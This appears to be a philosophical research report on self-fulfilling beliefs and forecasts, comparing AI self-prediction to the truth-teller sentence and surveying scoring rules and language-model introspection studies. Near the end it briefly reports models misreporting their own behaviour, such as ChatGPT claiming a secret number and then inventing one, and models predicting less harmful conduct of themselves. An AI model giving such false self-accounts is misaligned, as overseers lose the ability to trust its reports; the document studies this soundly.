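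This is a serious problem for the answer {0, 1} in Passport. If the traveller's credal set is {0, 1}, it is indeterminate whether his credence is at least 0.5, and the story leaves open what he does in that case. But he will either remember his passport or forget it. Suppose we add that travellers in this state always remember. He should then be certain that he will remember, and that certainty would make him forget. So {0, 1} is stable only if we leave out what a traveller with that credal set does.

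Bowen interprets the sets differently. For a proposition that is true exactly when the person's credence in it is below 0.5, she recommends suspending judgment, which she represents by a credal set. On her reading, the set stands for a definite attitude in which the person lacks certain beliefs about what is more likely than what. It does not mean that the person has one of the credences in the set and it is indeterminate which. She accepts that one can construct a new problem case from a proposition about the contents of the credal set itself. She answers that case with an indeterminate attitude, represented by a set of credal sets. One can build a further problem case from that attitude too, and she gives the same kind of answer at each level.

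The climber in Leap doesn't need any of this, since whatever sharp credence he has will match his chances.

### Rain and Leap

Campbell-Moore gives the same revision function for Leap and for an ordinary belief that it will rain tomorrow. A person's credence that it will rain is not evidence about whether it will, so reflecting on that credence gives no reason to change it, and ρ(x) = x. Every credal set is therefore non-undermining for rain, just as for Leap.

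One forecast of rain can still be better than another, since weather maps and dark clouds are evidence about rain, but ρ only takes account of what people learn from having the credence they have. If the chance of rain is 0.3 whatever anyone believes, then the response function is f(p) = 0.3 for every p, whereas for the climber f(p) = p. Reflection changes neither credence, in the case of rain because the credence has no influence on the outcome, and in the climber's case because the chance of success always equals the credence.

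Reaber derives a stricter requirement from the response function. He uses David Lewis's *Principal Principle*, which says roughly that someone who knows the chance of an event should have a credence equal to that chance. Suppose a person knows the response function f and their own credence c. They can work out that the chance is f(c), so their credence should be f(c). But their credence is c, so a rational person must have c = f(c). This allows only 0.3 for rain, but any credence from 0 to 1 for Leap.

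Campbell-Moore could incorporate this. She mentions in a note that one might let ρ(x) = x only for credences that already meet other requirements, such as the Principal Principle. Someone who knew that the chance of rain was 0.3 would then have to revise a credence of 0.8. But her account takes the revision function as given, so whoever supplies the function would have to build the difference between rain and Leap into it. Her theorem is meant to hold for every revision function, so this is not a defect in it, but it means that checking whether a belief survives reflection doesn't show whether the belief rests on outside evidence. To find that out, one has to ask what the chance would have been if the person had believed something else.

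### What evidence the climber has

Leap goes back to William James, who used a climber like this in the 1890s to argue that people may sometimes believe something before they have evidence for it, because believing it helps to make it true. Bowen lists three answers to the question of what the climber should believe. The first allows any credence, because each matches his chance of success. The second allows only 0 and 1, because they match what will actually happen. The third allows only 1, because then he is sure to get across. The third answer seems to depend on the climber's wish to survive, since he would be just as right if he were certain of failing.

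The climber's evidence doesn't favour any of these credences. He knows how his chances depend on his confidence, but by the Principal Principle this rules out none of them. The standard Bayesian rule for learning doesn't help much either. Under this rule, a person's credence in something after learning E should equal their earlier credence in it on the assumption that E. So before the climber reaches the chasm, he would have to estimate how likely he is to succeed if he faces it. But that depends on how confident he will be then. If he is almost sure that he would panic and drop to a credence of 0, his estimate should be close to 0. Reaber concludes from a similar case that the rule is circular here, because one has to know how the person will respond before one can use the rule to work out how they should respond.

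The climber might have learned from earlier jumps that he always panics. This would be good evidence about what he will believe, and therefore about whether he will fall. It is less clear that it could justify panicking again. As Reaber notes, a parallel argument would let someone with a long record of irrational credences justify another one, which seems wrong.

Another of Reaber's cases has the same response function as Leap. The king of Mars makes a captive his "advisor" on whether to execute prisoners. Each morning the captive studies a prisoner's case history, a mind reader measures the captive's credence that the prisoner will be executed, and the king sets the chance of execution to exactly that credence. Something in the case history may well make the captive confident, but it doesn't make a high credence any more correct than a low one. It would if the king read the case history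 himself and decided on the merits. The case history can therefore explain the captive's credence without being evidence for it.

### Accuracy

Another proposal is that people should have whatever credence they can expect to be most accurate. A common measure of inaccuracy is the *Brier score*, the square of the distance between the credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If the chance of rain is 0.3, a credence of p in rain has an expected Brier score of 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p². This is lowest when p = 0.3, which is also the credence the Principal Principle recommends.

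In Leap the chance changes with the credence, and the expected penalty is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The expected penalty is 0.25 for a credence of 0.5, 0.09 for a credence of 0.9, and zero for 0 and 1. All these credences match the chance, but the extreme ones also make the outcome certain. Judged by accuracy alone, 0 and 1 are therefore equally good and better than any credence in between. In the rain case a person reduces the penalty by fitting their credence to the world, but in Leap they reduce it by making the outcome easier to predict. Reaber finds it implausible that rationality requires anyone to choose an extreme credence for that reason.

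The problem is worse when one belief affects the accuracy of others. In another of Greaves's cases, Emily can see a child playing in front of her, and more children in a nearby summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the others has a one-half chance of coming out. If she is certain that the child isn't there, they will all come out. With ten children in the summerhouse, being certain that the first child is there gives Emily an expected penalty of 2.5, which is 0.25 for each of the ten. Being certain that the child isn't there gives her a penalty of only 1, because she is wrong about that child but can be certain, and right, about all the others. Yet it would clearly be irrational for her to deny what she can plainly see.

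Scoring each belief separately would avoid this result. But Antill (2018) observes in *Epistemic freedom revisited* that if the whole point of being rational is to acquire true beliefs, it is puzzling why anyone should restrict the scoring in this way. Even a restricted rule would favour extreme credences in Leap.

### The freedom to believe either way

David Velleman thinks that the climber needs no evidence for one outcome over the other. In *Epistemic freedom*, he defines epistemic freedom as the freedom to affirm any one of several incompatible propositions without risk of being wrong. According to Holton's lecture notes, *Free Will XV*, Velleman takes an intention to be a belief of this kind, a belief that one will do something as a result of having that very belief. Someone deciding what to have for lunch can say either "soup" or "salad" and be right. This freedom is compatible with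 determinism because it concerns what a person could correctly affirm, not what causes them to affirm it.

An obvious objection is that the belief becomes its own evidence only once the person has it, so that evidence can't be why they formed it. Velleman can reply that the climber forms the belief because he already knows that he would succeed if he believed he would.

Antill argues that this is the wrong kind of fact. Showing that a belief would be true usually requires showing that the thing believed is true, but self-fulfilling beliefs are an exception. In the all-or-nothing Leap, the climber can show that he would be right to be certain of either success or failure without showing which will happen. Antill concludes that if the aim of belief is to determine whether something is true, then it is neither permissible nor possible to form a self-fulfilling belief just because it would be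 useful. He adds that Velleman's later work with Nishi Shah describes the aim of belief in a way that supports this reading. Antill accepts that someone who thinks the aim is only to have true beliefs can still side with Velleman.

Antill's distinction is sound, but it is hard to apply to credences. If the question were whether to believe, the climber could withhold belief until he had evidence. In the original Leap, however, he has no neutral credence available. A credence of 0.5 gives him a chance of 0.5, and he has no more evidence for it than he would have for 0.9. If he needs independent evidence for a particular credence, every sharp credence he could have is unjustified. Reaber, who defends Velleman's view with some reservations, asks what purpose such a requirement would serve, since it wouldn't make anyone's beliefs truer, more accurate or more reliable. He also argues that a person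 whose credence doesn't match the chance should at least be allowed to move to one that does.

Reaber admits that neither of these arguments is decisive, but they make it plausible that the climber may have any credence he likes. However, every credence is then equally permissible, so its being permissible can't be his reason for having one rather than another.

### When the requirements themselves are indeterminate

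What rationality requires may also sometimes be indeterminate. The usual example is the sentence "I do not believe that this sentence is true", a counterpart of L. Suppose Alpha always knows what she believes. If she believes the sentence, she knows that she believes it, so she can see that it is false. If she doesn't believe it, she knows that too, so she can see that it is true. She seems bound to break some rule of rationality whatever she does.

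One response is that Alpha should have an indeterminate belief, a state that is neither believing nor failing to believe. The alternative leaves her attitudes sharp and applies supervaluation to the rules instead. The conflict can be resolved in several ways, each permitting a different combination of attitudes, and nothing settles which is correct. It is then indeterminate whether Alpha may believe the sentence. She has no definitely rational option, but she can avoid doing anything definitely irrational.

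This doesn't carry over directly to the all-or-nothing Leap. Both 0 and 1 are stable there, so there is no conflict to resolve, and Velleman would say that the climber is definitely permitted to have either. To call the requirements indeterminate, one would need a reason to think that they can't permit both. Antill reports near-universal support for one such reason, the view that a single rule can't permit someone to believe something and also permit them, in the same context, to disbelieve it. Someone who accepts that view could say that the climber is permitted to have only one of the two credences, and that nothing determines which. A climber who was certain of success would then be neither definitely rational nor definitely irrational, even though he would succeed.

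## The case for treating self-prediction as a truth-teller

If a controller copies whatever a forecaster announces, the forecaster is in the same position as the climber in Leap. Self-prediction comes closest to K in such cases. The usual test for a right answer still applies to both the forecast and K, but every candidate answer passes it. K satisfies the truth schema whether it is true or false, and every forecast p satisfies f(p) = p.

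The case for the analogy rests on two claims. The first is that a forecaster gains no evidence for one answer over another by trying to find out what it is going to say. Its designers could reward it for accuracy and let the reward determine its answer, but that would not supply such evidence either. The second claim is that forecasts with several correct answers also occur outside thought experiments.

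### Existence without uniqueness

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy it described. Grunberg and Modigliani gave what became the standard reply in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon published a similar one the same year. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which affect nothing, from public ones, which may change what happens. They asked whether a public prediction could still come true.

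Grunberg and Modigliani's example was the price of a commodity, which depends on what suppliers expect it to be. Their expectations depend on the published forecast P, so the price is a function of P, the response function R(P). A correct public prediction is a fixed point of R, meaning a P for which R(P) = P. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that there is at least one if R is continuous and bounded. Simon applied the same theorem, Brouwer's, to election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the underdog.

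Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) illustrate Simon's argument in *Performative Prediction* with a square whose diagonal marks the points where forecast and outcome are equal. An unbroken pencil line from the left edge of the square to the right edge has to touch that diagonal.

The argument guarantees that the line meets the diagonal at least once. The line for the bank forecast crosses it three times, and the line for f(p) = p is the diagonal itself.

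Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events are those of private prediction. That seems wrong if there are several correct answers. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and might never learn this. But if R were the copying function, even a forecaster that knew R, and so knew exactly how the world responds to each forecast, could not tell which one to publish, whereas a private forecaster who knew that much would have nothing left to work out.

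In Palacio-Vera's model, some people are "trackers", who do whatever they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If nearly everyone is a tracker and people fully believe public predictions, a correct public prediction can be possible even when a correct private one is not. So the forecaster may be able to get the answer right by announcing it, even if they couldn't have found it out beforehand.

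Much of the later criticism of the 1954 papers was about whether a correct prediction exists, so it bears more on the resemblance to L than on the resemblance to K. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* tries to refute Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) mentions the view that social responses are hardly ever continuous. Votes, for example, come in whole numbers, so the pencil line is really a row of dots that could cross the diagonal without landing on it. But if neighbouring forecasts have nearly the same effect, some forecast will be off by only a few votes. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) raises a more serious problem. In a model of exchange under uncertainty, even well-behaved economies may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the prediction is based on a very narrow class of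 data.

The 1954 proofs also gave no practical way to find a correct prediction. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a learner can do this efficiently by publishing predictions and observing what happens, without knowing R and even if R has jumps. The resulting forecasts are partly random, and "correct" means that they match outcomes on average across a chosen collection of tests. But Perdomo also shows that a predictor can pass all such tests and explain none of the variation in outcomes. With the copying controller, for example, a forecaster who always announces 0.5 will find that the lamp is on half the time. That forecast is perfectly accurate as a probability but doesn't help anyone predict whether the lamp will be on today. Always announcing 1 would be just as correct and far more informative.

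Multiplicity has received less attention than existence, although economists returned to it in the 1980s with models of "sunspot" equilibria, in which an irrelevant signal can move the economy because people expect it to. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, makes it the central problem for AI systems built only to answer questions. A founder asks such a system how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. If the system announces 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the announcement will make that figure correct. Heitzig objects that the question gives no grounds for picking one of the three, so the system's rule for picking must come from somewhere else.

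### A simulation inside a simulation

Suppose the forecaster tries to find its answer by examining itself. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, discusses an imaginary prediction machine from a story by Abram Demski. Maxwell supposes that the machine models most of the world roughly and simulates in more detail whatever matters most to the question. If its own next prediction matters most, it has to simulate itself making that prediction. The simulated machine then has to answer the same question and starts its own simulation, and so on, so a naive version of the machine might never finish.

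For the copying controller, the whole calculation amounts to a program with one line:

x = x

The program needs the value of x before it can return one, so it never returns a value. K likewise never gets a truth value in Kripke's stages, because it can get one at a given stage only if it already had one at an earlier stage.

The regress alone doesn't show that the forecaster resembles K rather than L. The program x = x never returns a value, but neither does x = 1 − x, which represents a controller that works against the forecast, or x = 0.99x + 0.003, which represents a controller that starts from 0.3 and moves 99% of the way to the forecast. All three calculations are ungrounded. A forecaster that noticed the regress could stop simulating and solve the equation instead. This gives 0.5 for x = 1 − x and 0.3 for x = 0.99x + 0.003, but x = x, the case that resembles K, reduces to 0 = 0 and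 leaves x undetermined.

A real machine can't run for ever, so its answer will depend on how the simulation stops. Maxwell considers a monitor that detects when a simulation is using resources without producing anything, and replaces it with a cruder model. The cruder model might be a generalization from the machine's record, for example that the machine tends to make gloomy prophecies that come true. The machine would then predict another gloomy prophecy, although Maxwell notes that it would not have selected the prophecy for being self-fulfilling.

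These discussions also raise the possibility that one of the simulated machines crashes. This could happen if each machine underestimates its resources, so that the innermost one runs out first. The machine simulating it then calculates what would happen if the forecaster crashed and announced nothing. The next machine up calculates what would happen if the forecaster announced that result, and so on. Each layer applies f once more to the number from the layer below.

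How much the crash matters depends on the controller. Suppose the lamp stays off if no forecast arrives, so the innermost number is 0. If the controller switches the lamp on only for forecasts below 0.5, successive layers give 1, 0, 1, 0, and the final answer depends on whether the number of layers is odd or even. If the controller starts from 0.3 and moves 99% of the way to the forecast, the numbers rise slowly towards 0.3, and with enough layers the starting point would not matter. If the controller copies the forecast, every layer passes up 0. If the lamp instead came on when no forecast arrived, every layer would pass up 1. Either answer would be correct, but it would depend on what the lamp does after a crash that never happened in the real machine.

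The forecaster might try to use its knowledge of itself more directly. An engineer in Demski's story argues that the answer isn't separate from the observation it predicts, so the probability of that observation given the prediction has to be one. Maxwell objects that the machine can't use this until it has worked out what it will predict. One reply in the comments is that a machine could become fairly predictable to itself and so have a good guess. With the copying controller, though, a record of past predictions would support predicting the same number again, whatever it was, just as the climber's record of panicking supports more panicking.

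A forecaster that never simulates itself, and only learns from past outcomes, can end up in a similar position. Another commenter on Maxwell's post describes a learner that predicts A or B each round, in proportion to how often it thinks each occurs. Predicting B always makes B happen, while predicting A makes A happen 99% of the time and B the other 1%. If the learner predicts B in a fraction q of rounds, B happens in a fraction q + 0.01(1 − q), which is larger than q unless q is 1. The learner therefore drifts towards always predicting B. If predicting A always made A happen, B would happen in exactly a fraction q of rounds, and any value of q could sustain itself.

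Language models trained on their own output have this kind of freedom in a simple mathematical setting. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) studies models that learn how often each token follows another, generate new text, and learn again from that text. With only two tokens, 0 and 1, and unlimited text, a model reproduces itself exactly whenever the pairs 01 and 10 are equally common. Requiring the model to match the text it produces therefore doesn't determine the share of 0s, which can be anything from none to all. Real language models also learn from text that people wrote, which is one reason to expect less freedom in practice.

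### Whether a score can decide

Rewarding accuracy looks like a better way to settle the answer, since this is how designers train forecasting systems anyway. A scoring rule gives each forecast a score that depends on what happens. Let S(p, q) be the expected score for announcing p when the probability of the event is q. The rule is *strictly proper* if

S(q, q) > S(p, q) for every p other than q.

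Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster whose forecast doesn't affect the event gets the highest expected score by announcing the probability they actually believe. One such rule subtracts the squared error, known as the Brier score, from 1. Another gives the logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to what happened. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the standard training of large language models uses the equivalent of this logarithmic rule.

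With the copying controller, the expected squared error is p(1 − p), as it was for the climber, so the expected score under the first rule is 1 − p(1 − p). The second column of the table gives some values of this score, and the third shows the effect of adding 0.1 whenever the lamp is on. These calculations and the worked scores that follow are original to this report.

| Forecast p | Expected score | Expected score with the bonus |
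|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Without the bonus, 0 and 1 tie for the best score, as they did for the climber. The score therefore rules out neither answer to the question "Will you answer yes to this question?", where 0 and 1 are the only possible answers.

The bonus breaks the tie in favour of 1. The rule is still proper, because a forecaster who can't influence the lamp expects a bonus of 0.1q whatever it announces, and so still does best by announcing q. Subtracting 0.1 instead would have favoured 0, and a millionth of a point would have worked as well as a tenth. The controller and everything the forecaster knows about it are the same in every version.

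Choosing a different strictly proper rule doesn't avoid this. Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery showed in 2007 that under any such rule the expected score for an honest forecast, S(p, p), is a strictly convex function of p, so between any two points its graph lies below the straight line joining them. With the copying controller every forecast is honest, so S(p, p) is the expected score for every forecast p. It is therefore highest at 0, at 1, or at both, depending on the rule.

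Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper scoring rule and any probability p* strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function for which p* is the only correct forecast but another forecast has a higher expected score. They start with the copying function f(p) = p, which mathematicians call the identity function. With this function, some forecast p′ scores higher than p* because of the sag in the graph. They then pull f slightly towards p*, which makes p* the only fixed point. If the pull is weak enough, the scores hardly change, so p′ still scores higher even though it is now slightly wrong.

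If the response function is f(p) = 0.99p + 0.003, the only correct forecast is 0.3, which has an expected score of 0.79. Announcing 0 gives the lamp a 0.003 chance of being on and has an expected score of 0.997, while announcing 1 has an expected score of 0.993. A forecaster that maximizes its expected score will therefore announce 0. Here a fact about the controller does break the tie, since 0.3 is closer to 0 than to 1. But the bonus of 0.1 outweighs that fact, because it raises the expected value of announcing 1 to about 1.09, while the value of announcing 0 stays below 1.

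Such errors also occur outside specially constructed cases. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both correct and the best-scoring one. They also simulated forecasts of five possible outcomes under 948 random linear response functions, using a scoring rule equivalent to squared error. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced averaged 0.10.

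The bank example shows how much can depend on how forecasts are scored. Under the squared-error rule, the correct forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 each have an expected score of 0.91, and the correct forecast of 0.6 has 0.76. Announcing 1 produces a run with probability 0.946 and has a higher expected score than any of them, also 0.946. Suppose the newspaper subtracts 0.1 from the AI's score whenever there is a run. The rule is still strictly proper, and a similar deduction would make no difference to an honest weather forecaster. But the AI's highest-scoring forecast falls to about 0.03 and the probability of a run to about 0.08, so the bank probably survives.

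A better scoring rule can reduce the inaccuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes/no events, given any limit on how steeply the response function can change, some strictly proper rule keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to correct as one likes. But the penalty for a given misstatement must then be vastly larger in some parts of the range than in others, and this disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. For events with three or more outcomes, no proper rule can keep the forecast this accurate.

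Even a rule that kept forecasts accurate would still score some correct forecasts higher than others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a correct forecast lying between two other correct forecasts can never have the highest score of the three, again because of the sag. In the startup example, this excludes 0.8 and leaves 0.1 and 0.9. Squared error gives these two the same score, and adding a small bonus for success or failure breaks the tie. The founder would then get a definite answer that turned out to be correct, but that answer would depend on how forecasts are scored rather than on any evidence about her company.

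## The case against: a prediction has causes and a subject matter

One can accept everything said so far about response functions and scoring rules and still think a self-prediction is nothing like K. A prediction is about an ordinary event, such as a lamp being on or a word appearing on a screen, whereas K is about only its own truth. A predictor's answer also has causes, while nothing causes K to be true or false. The strength of these objections depends partly on what a predictor can find out about itself, which researchers have tested many times on language models.

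### An answer is an ordinary fact

Suppose someone asks a language model "Will you answer yes to this question?" and it answers yes, in effect claiming that its answer is yes. Anyone can check this claim by looking at the screen, without first deciding whether some other sentence is true. The claim is therefore grounded, as is "Jack is short" when "Jack" names that very sentence, since anyone can check the sentence's length. The truth-teller, K, allows no such check. Kripke remarks that such sentences "yield no determinate truth conditions", whereas the model's claim is clearly true if its answer is yes and false otherwise.

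Calling K true also does nothing to make it true. If one person calls K true and another calls it false, neither has given the other a reason to change their mind. But once the model has answered yes, anyone who says it answered no is wrong.

All this seems right, but the fact it appeals to doesn't exist until the prediction has been made, so it can't help the predictor. *I am a Strange Dataset* (2024) tests whether language models understand statements about their own wording. One item consists of the question "My last line has how many words?" followed by an answer as the last line. The item is true if that line is "Two words" and false if it is "Seven words", which also has only two. But "Exactly three words" and "There are four here" would also have made it true. Each completed version has an ordinary truth value, which a reader can find by counting. Whoever writes the last line can't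 find the right answer that way, because there is nothing to count until they have written something.

A forecast of tomorrow's rain is grounded even though the rain doesn't exist yet, because today's pressure maps are evidence about the rain whatever the forecaster announces. A model predicting its own choice would be in a similar position if something about it already amounted to that choice before it answered.

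*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment to detect such a choice. The researchers showed a model ten numbered options, told it to choose one secretly, and had it reply only "DONE". Every run that reached this point had the same transcript, so the model was in the same state each time, and no run could contain a secret choice that the others lacked. The models could keep a choice once there was one, because when the researchers let sampling pick an option and left it in the transcript, the model's later preference matched it in about 99% of branches.

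*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) reports something similar in ordinary use, though its evidence is only five guessing games. ChatGPT claimed in all five to have picked a secret number. When the experimenter asked for the number, ChatGPT made one up four times and once admitted that it had forgotten.

However, a state that is the same in every run can still favour one option. If the model would name option 7 in 95 runs out of 100, its odds of naming that option are already settled before it answers. So the objection refutes the claim that a self-prediction literally is a truth-teller, but it leaves open whether the predictor has anything to base its answer on.

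### Weights, prompts and odds

A language model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. Together with the text so far, they determine a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling procedure then picks one. Someone with a copy of the weights could therefore calculate, before the model answers, how likely it is to answer yes, but nobody could do a similar calculation for K. If the person calculates 0.8 and keeps the figure private, 0.8 is the one correct forecast.

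Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, traced one such cause. They asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for a number between 1 and 30, so any of thirty answers would have been correct. In one case the model answered 17, but it answered 15 when they increased a single internal activation just before the answer. Both answers began with the digit 1, and they had ended the intervention before the model processed that digit. The change must therefore have reached the second digit through internal state that the model carried forward.

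The same neuron also affected the model's answers to other wordings of the request. When the request was for a number between 1 and 40, switching the neuron off raised the share of 17s from 2% to 77%. Huang and Liu searched for a neuron with a strong effect and picked out the 17-to-15 case afterwards, so neither result shows how typical such neurons are. They also don't claim to have found where the model's preference came from.

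Other experiments suggest that models start forming some answers well before they write them. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would call an external tool. In some cases the probe succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), probes could estimate how much of a reply remained, and altering the relevant activations changed the reply's length. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes a model that drafts all parts of a reply together and refines them in steps. In one example, before settling the words,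 the model estimated fairly accurately that its reply would be about 50 tokens long.

A successful probe doesn't always reveal a decision, though. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a probe that was at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote its final answer in the conclusion, and 86% accurate one token before. Such a probe may only be detecting the word the model is about to write.

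The causal objection is right that something produces the answer, but a cause of an answer need not be evidence for it. Activations also cause a model to answer "15" when someone asks for 7 + 8. A competent model would have answered "16" if the question had been 7 + 9, so its activations depend on which answer is correct. The activation that turned 17 into 15 did not depend on correctness in this way, because both numbers were equally good answers before and after the change. This is also why Velleman could say that epistemic freedom is compatible with determinism.

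The objection would be stronger if a model could detect its own leaning towards yes and base its answer on that. The leaning would then be evidence for the answer as well as a cause of it, and the answer would rest on a fact that held before the model gave it. Whether models can detect such a leaning is an empirical question.

### Predicting a reply to another prompt

Much of the research on this question follows "Looking Inward", a 2024 paper by Felix Binder and colleagues. They fine-tuned language models (trained them further) to predict features of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second word. They also trained other models to predict the same replies. The models that predicted themselves did better, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews this work. Binder's team took this as evidence of *privileged access*,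 meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural data lacks.

A question of this kind has an independent answer, which one can find by giving the model the other prompt and reading its output. The earlier prediction has no effect on that output, so the response function is flat, as it was for the controller that ignored the announcement.

A high score may still not show that a model knows anything about itself. One sceptic, commenting on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a post about Binder's results, suggests that the models treat "What would be the third letter of your response?" as "What is the third letter of the answer?" A model that did this would work out the answer and report its third letter. It would do better on its own replies because it would be answering the same question twice.

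Models may also predict themselves well because they predict similar models well, and every model is most similar to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controls for this similarity and tests models that were not specially trained to predict themselves. The researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgments tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models.

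*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) reports a related test of whether models can judge their own *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's sampling is. Four models wrote sentences at low or high temperatures, and the researchers compared how well a model judged its own temperature with how well another model judged it from the same prompt and sentence. The models had no advantage in judging their own, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

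The 2026 results are mixed. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict, without written reasoning, a specified one of the first ten words of a reply to another prompt. They also asked which side the models would eventually take in ethical dilemmas. Across all their tasks, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). In the dilemmas, GPT 5.2's predictions came closer to the choices it made after reasoning than its immediate answers did.

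The model may have produced the dilemma result by making a better attempt at the dilemma, without consulting anything about itself. Naphade and colleagues conjecture, from experiments on another model, that asking for a prediction spreads the model's attention more widely over the dilemma and leads it to analyze the dilemma more carefully.

The evidence in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is harder to explain that way. The researchers gave predictor models either a model's explanation of its own behaviour or one written by a model from a different family. The self-explanations helped more, even when the other explainer was the stronger model. Some of the advantage could come from a model having seen its own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce written reasoning.

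But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no such advantage in a direct version of Binder's comparison. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each on claims about its own behaviour and claims about the other's. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as accurately as the other learned to predict its own.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. In one example, adding a misleading sentence to a simple arithmetic problem shifted the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten GPT-5.5 runs and all ten Gemini 3.1 Pro runs. Both models predicted that their answers would stay the same. Training improved such predictions, but a trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama model could. Self-prediction did have an advantage in a comparison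 of Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B.

The most thorough negative evidence comes from *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026). The study used nine sets of tests to measure how often twelve models did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and asked the models to predict these rates. The table gives the average correlation between various predictions and a model's actual behaviour, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

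| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a general description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" with the same questions | 0.28 |
| The average of what other models predicted about themselves from those questions | 0.35 |

A model's predictions about itself were therefore no better a guide to its behaviour than its predictions about AI systems in general. Models also predicted less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves.

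Those predictions were about general tendencies, but "Will you answer yes to this question?" is about a single reply. Blandfort and Pawar found that training in Binder's style raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on features of single replies from 45.8% to 73.6%, but barely changed the correlation for its general self-reports, which went from 0.18 to 0.19. They hypothesize that a feature of the next reply is already present in the model's activations when it processes the prompt, so training only has to connect it to the output. If they are right, self-knowledge is most likely to exist for single replies, which is the kind the better version of the causal objection depends on.

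An earlier result makes that less likely when nothing favours either option. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a test by Rudolf Laine and colleagues in which a model had to predict which of two equally applicable decision rules it would use. Every model they tested did only slightly better than chance.

### Predicting the reply now being given

None of these tests puts a model in the climber's position, because in each one the prediction is separate from the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar state that their method assumes asking a model about its behaviour doesn't influence that behaviour. The question "Will you answer yes to this question?" can't meet that assumption, because the answer is the behaviour.

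The closest experiment is an older one on reply length. In *Response Length Perception and Sequence Scheduling*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2023) wanted to group short replies together so that computers could process them more efficiently. They gave models 175 instructions and told them to begin each reply by estimating its length in words. They then compared the errors in these estimates with the errors when a model's estimate had to match the length of a separate reply, written without any estimate in view.

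| Model | Average error within the same reply | Average error for a separate reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22 words | 100 words |
| Claude | 37 words | 63 words |
| ChatGPT | 51 words | 89 words |
| Vicuna-13B | 94 words | 92 words |
| Vicuna-7B | 123 words | 122 words |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and Claude adjusted their replies to fit the number they had just written, while the two small Vicuna models almost ignored it. GPT-4's response function was somewhat like that of the controller that copies the forecast, and Vicuna's was like that of the controller that ignores it. GPT-4's error would then be small partly because it kept to its estimate, so the error would be a poor measure of how much information it had beforehand about what it would write.

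The comparison doesn't quite establish this. Replies to the same instruction vary in length, so an estimate could fit one reply better than another without influencing either. A cleaner test would replace the model's estimate with a different number before it continues, then check whether the reply's length changed to match. The parallel with K is also limited because the instruction restricts the length. A maths puzzle for children could reasonably take 40 or 80 words, but not three.

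*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) uses a similar prompt but scores the estimate against a reply from a separate run, so the question again has an independent answer. For base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, estimated and actual length were almost uncorrelated. Fine-tuned models did only a little better, but probes of their activations did much better. So a model may contain the information without being able to report it.

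Training a model to predict itself can create a slower version of the same dependence. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of how readily the models agreed with things, and this training changed how readily they agreed. Afterwards, a model describing itself could partly be describing how it behaved before training. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, because the goal is a model whose behaviour still matches the records after it has learned from them. Gemma-4-31B changed so little that it nearly reached a fixed point after one round, whereas Llama-3.3-70B changed about five times as much. The researchers didn't test whether different starting records would lead the same model to different fixed points, which a resemblance to K would require.

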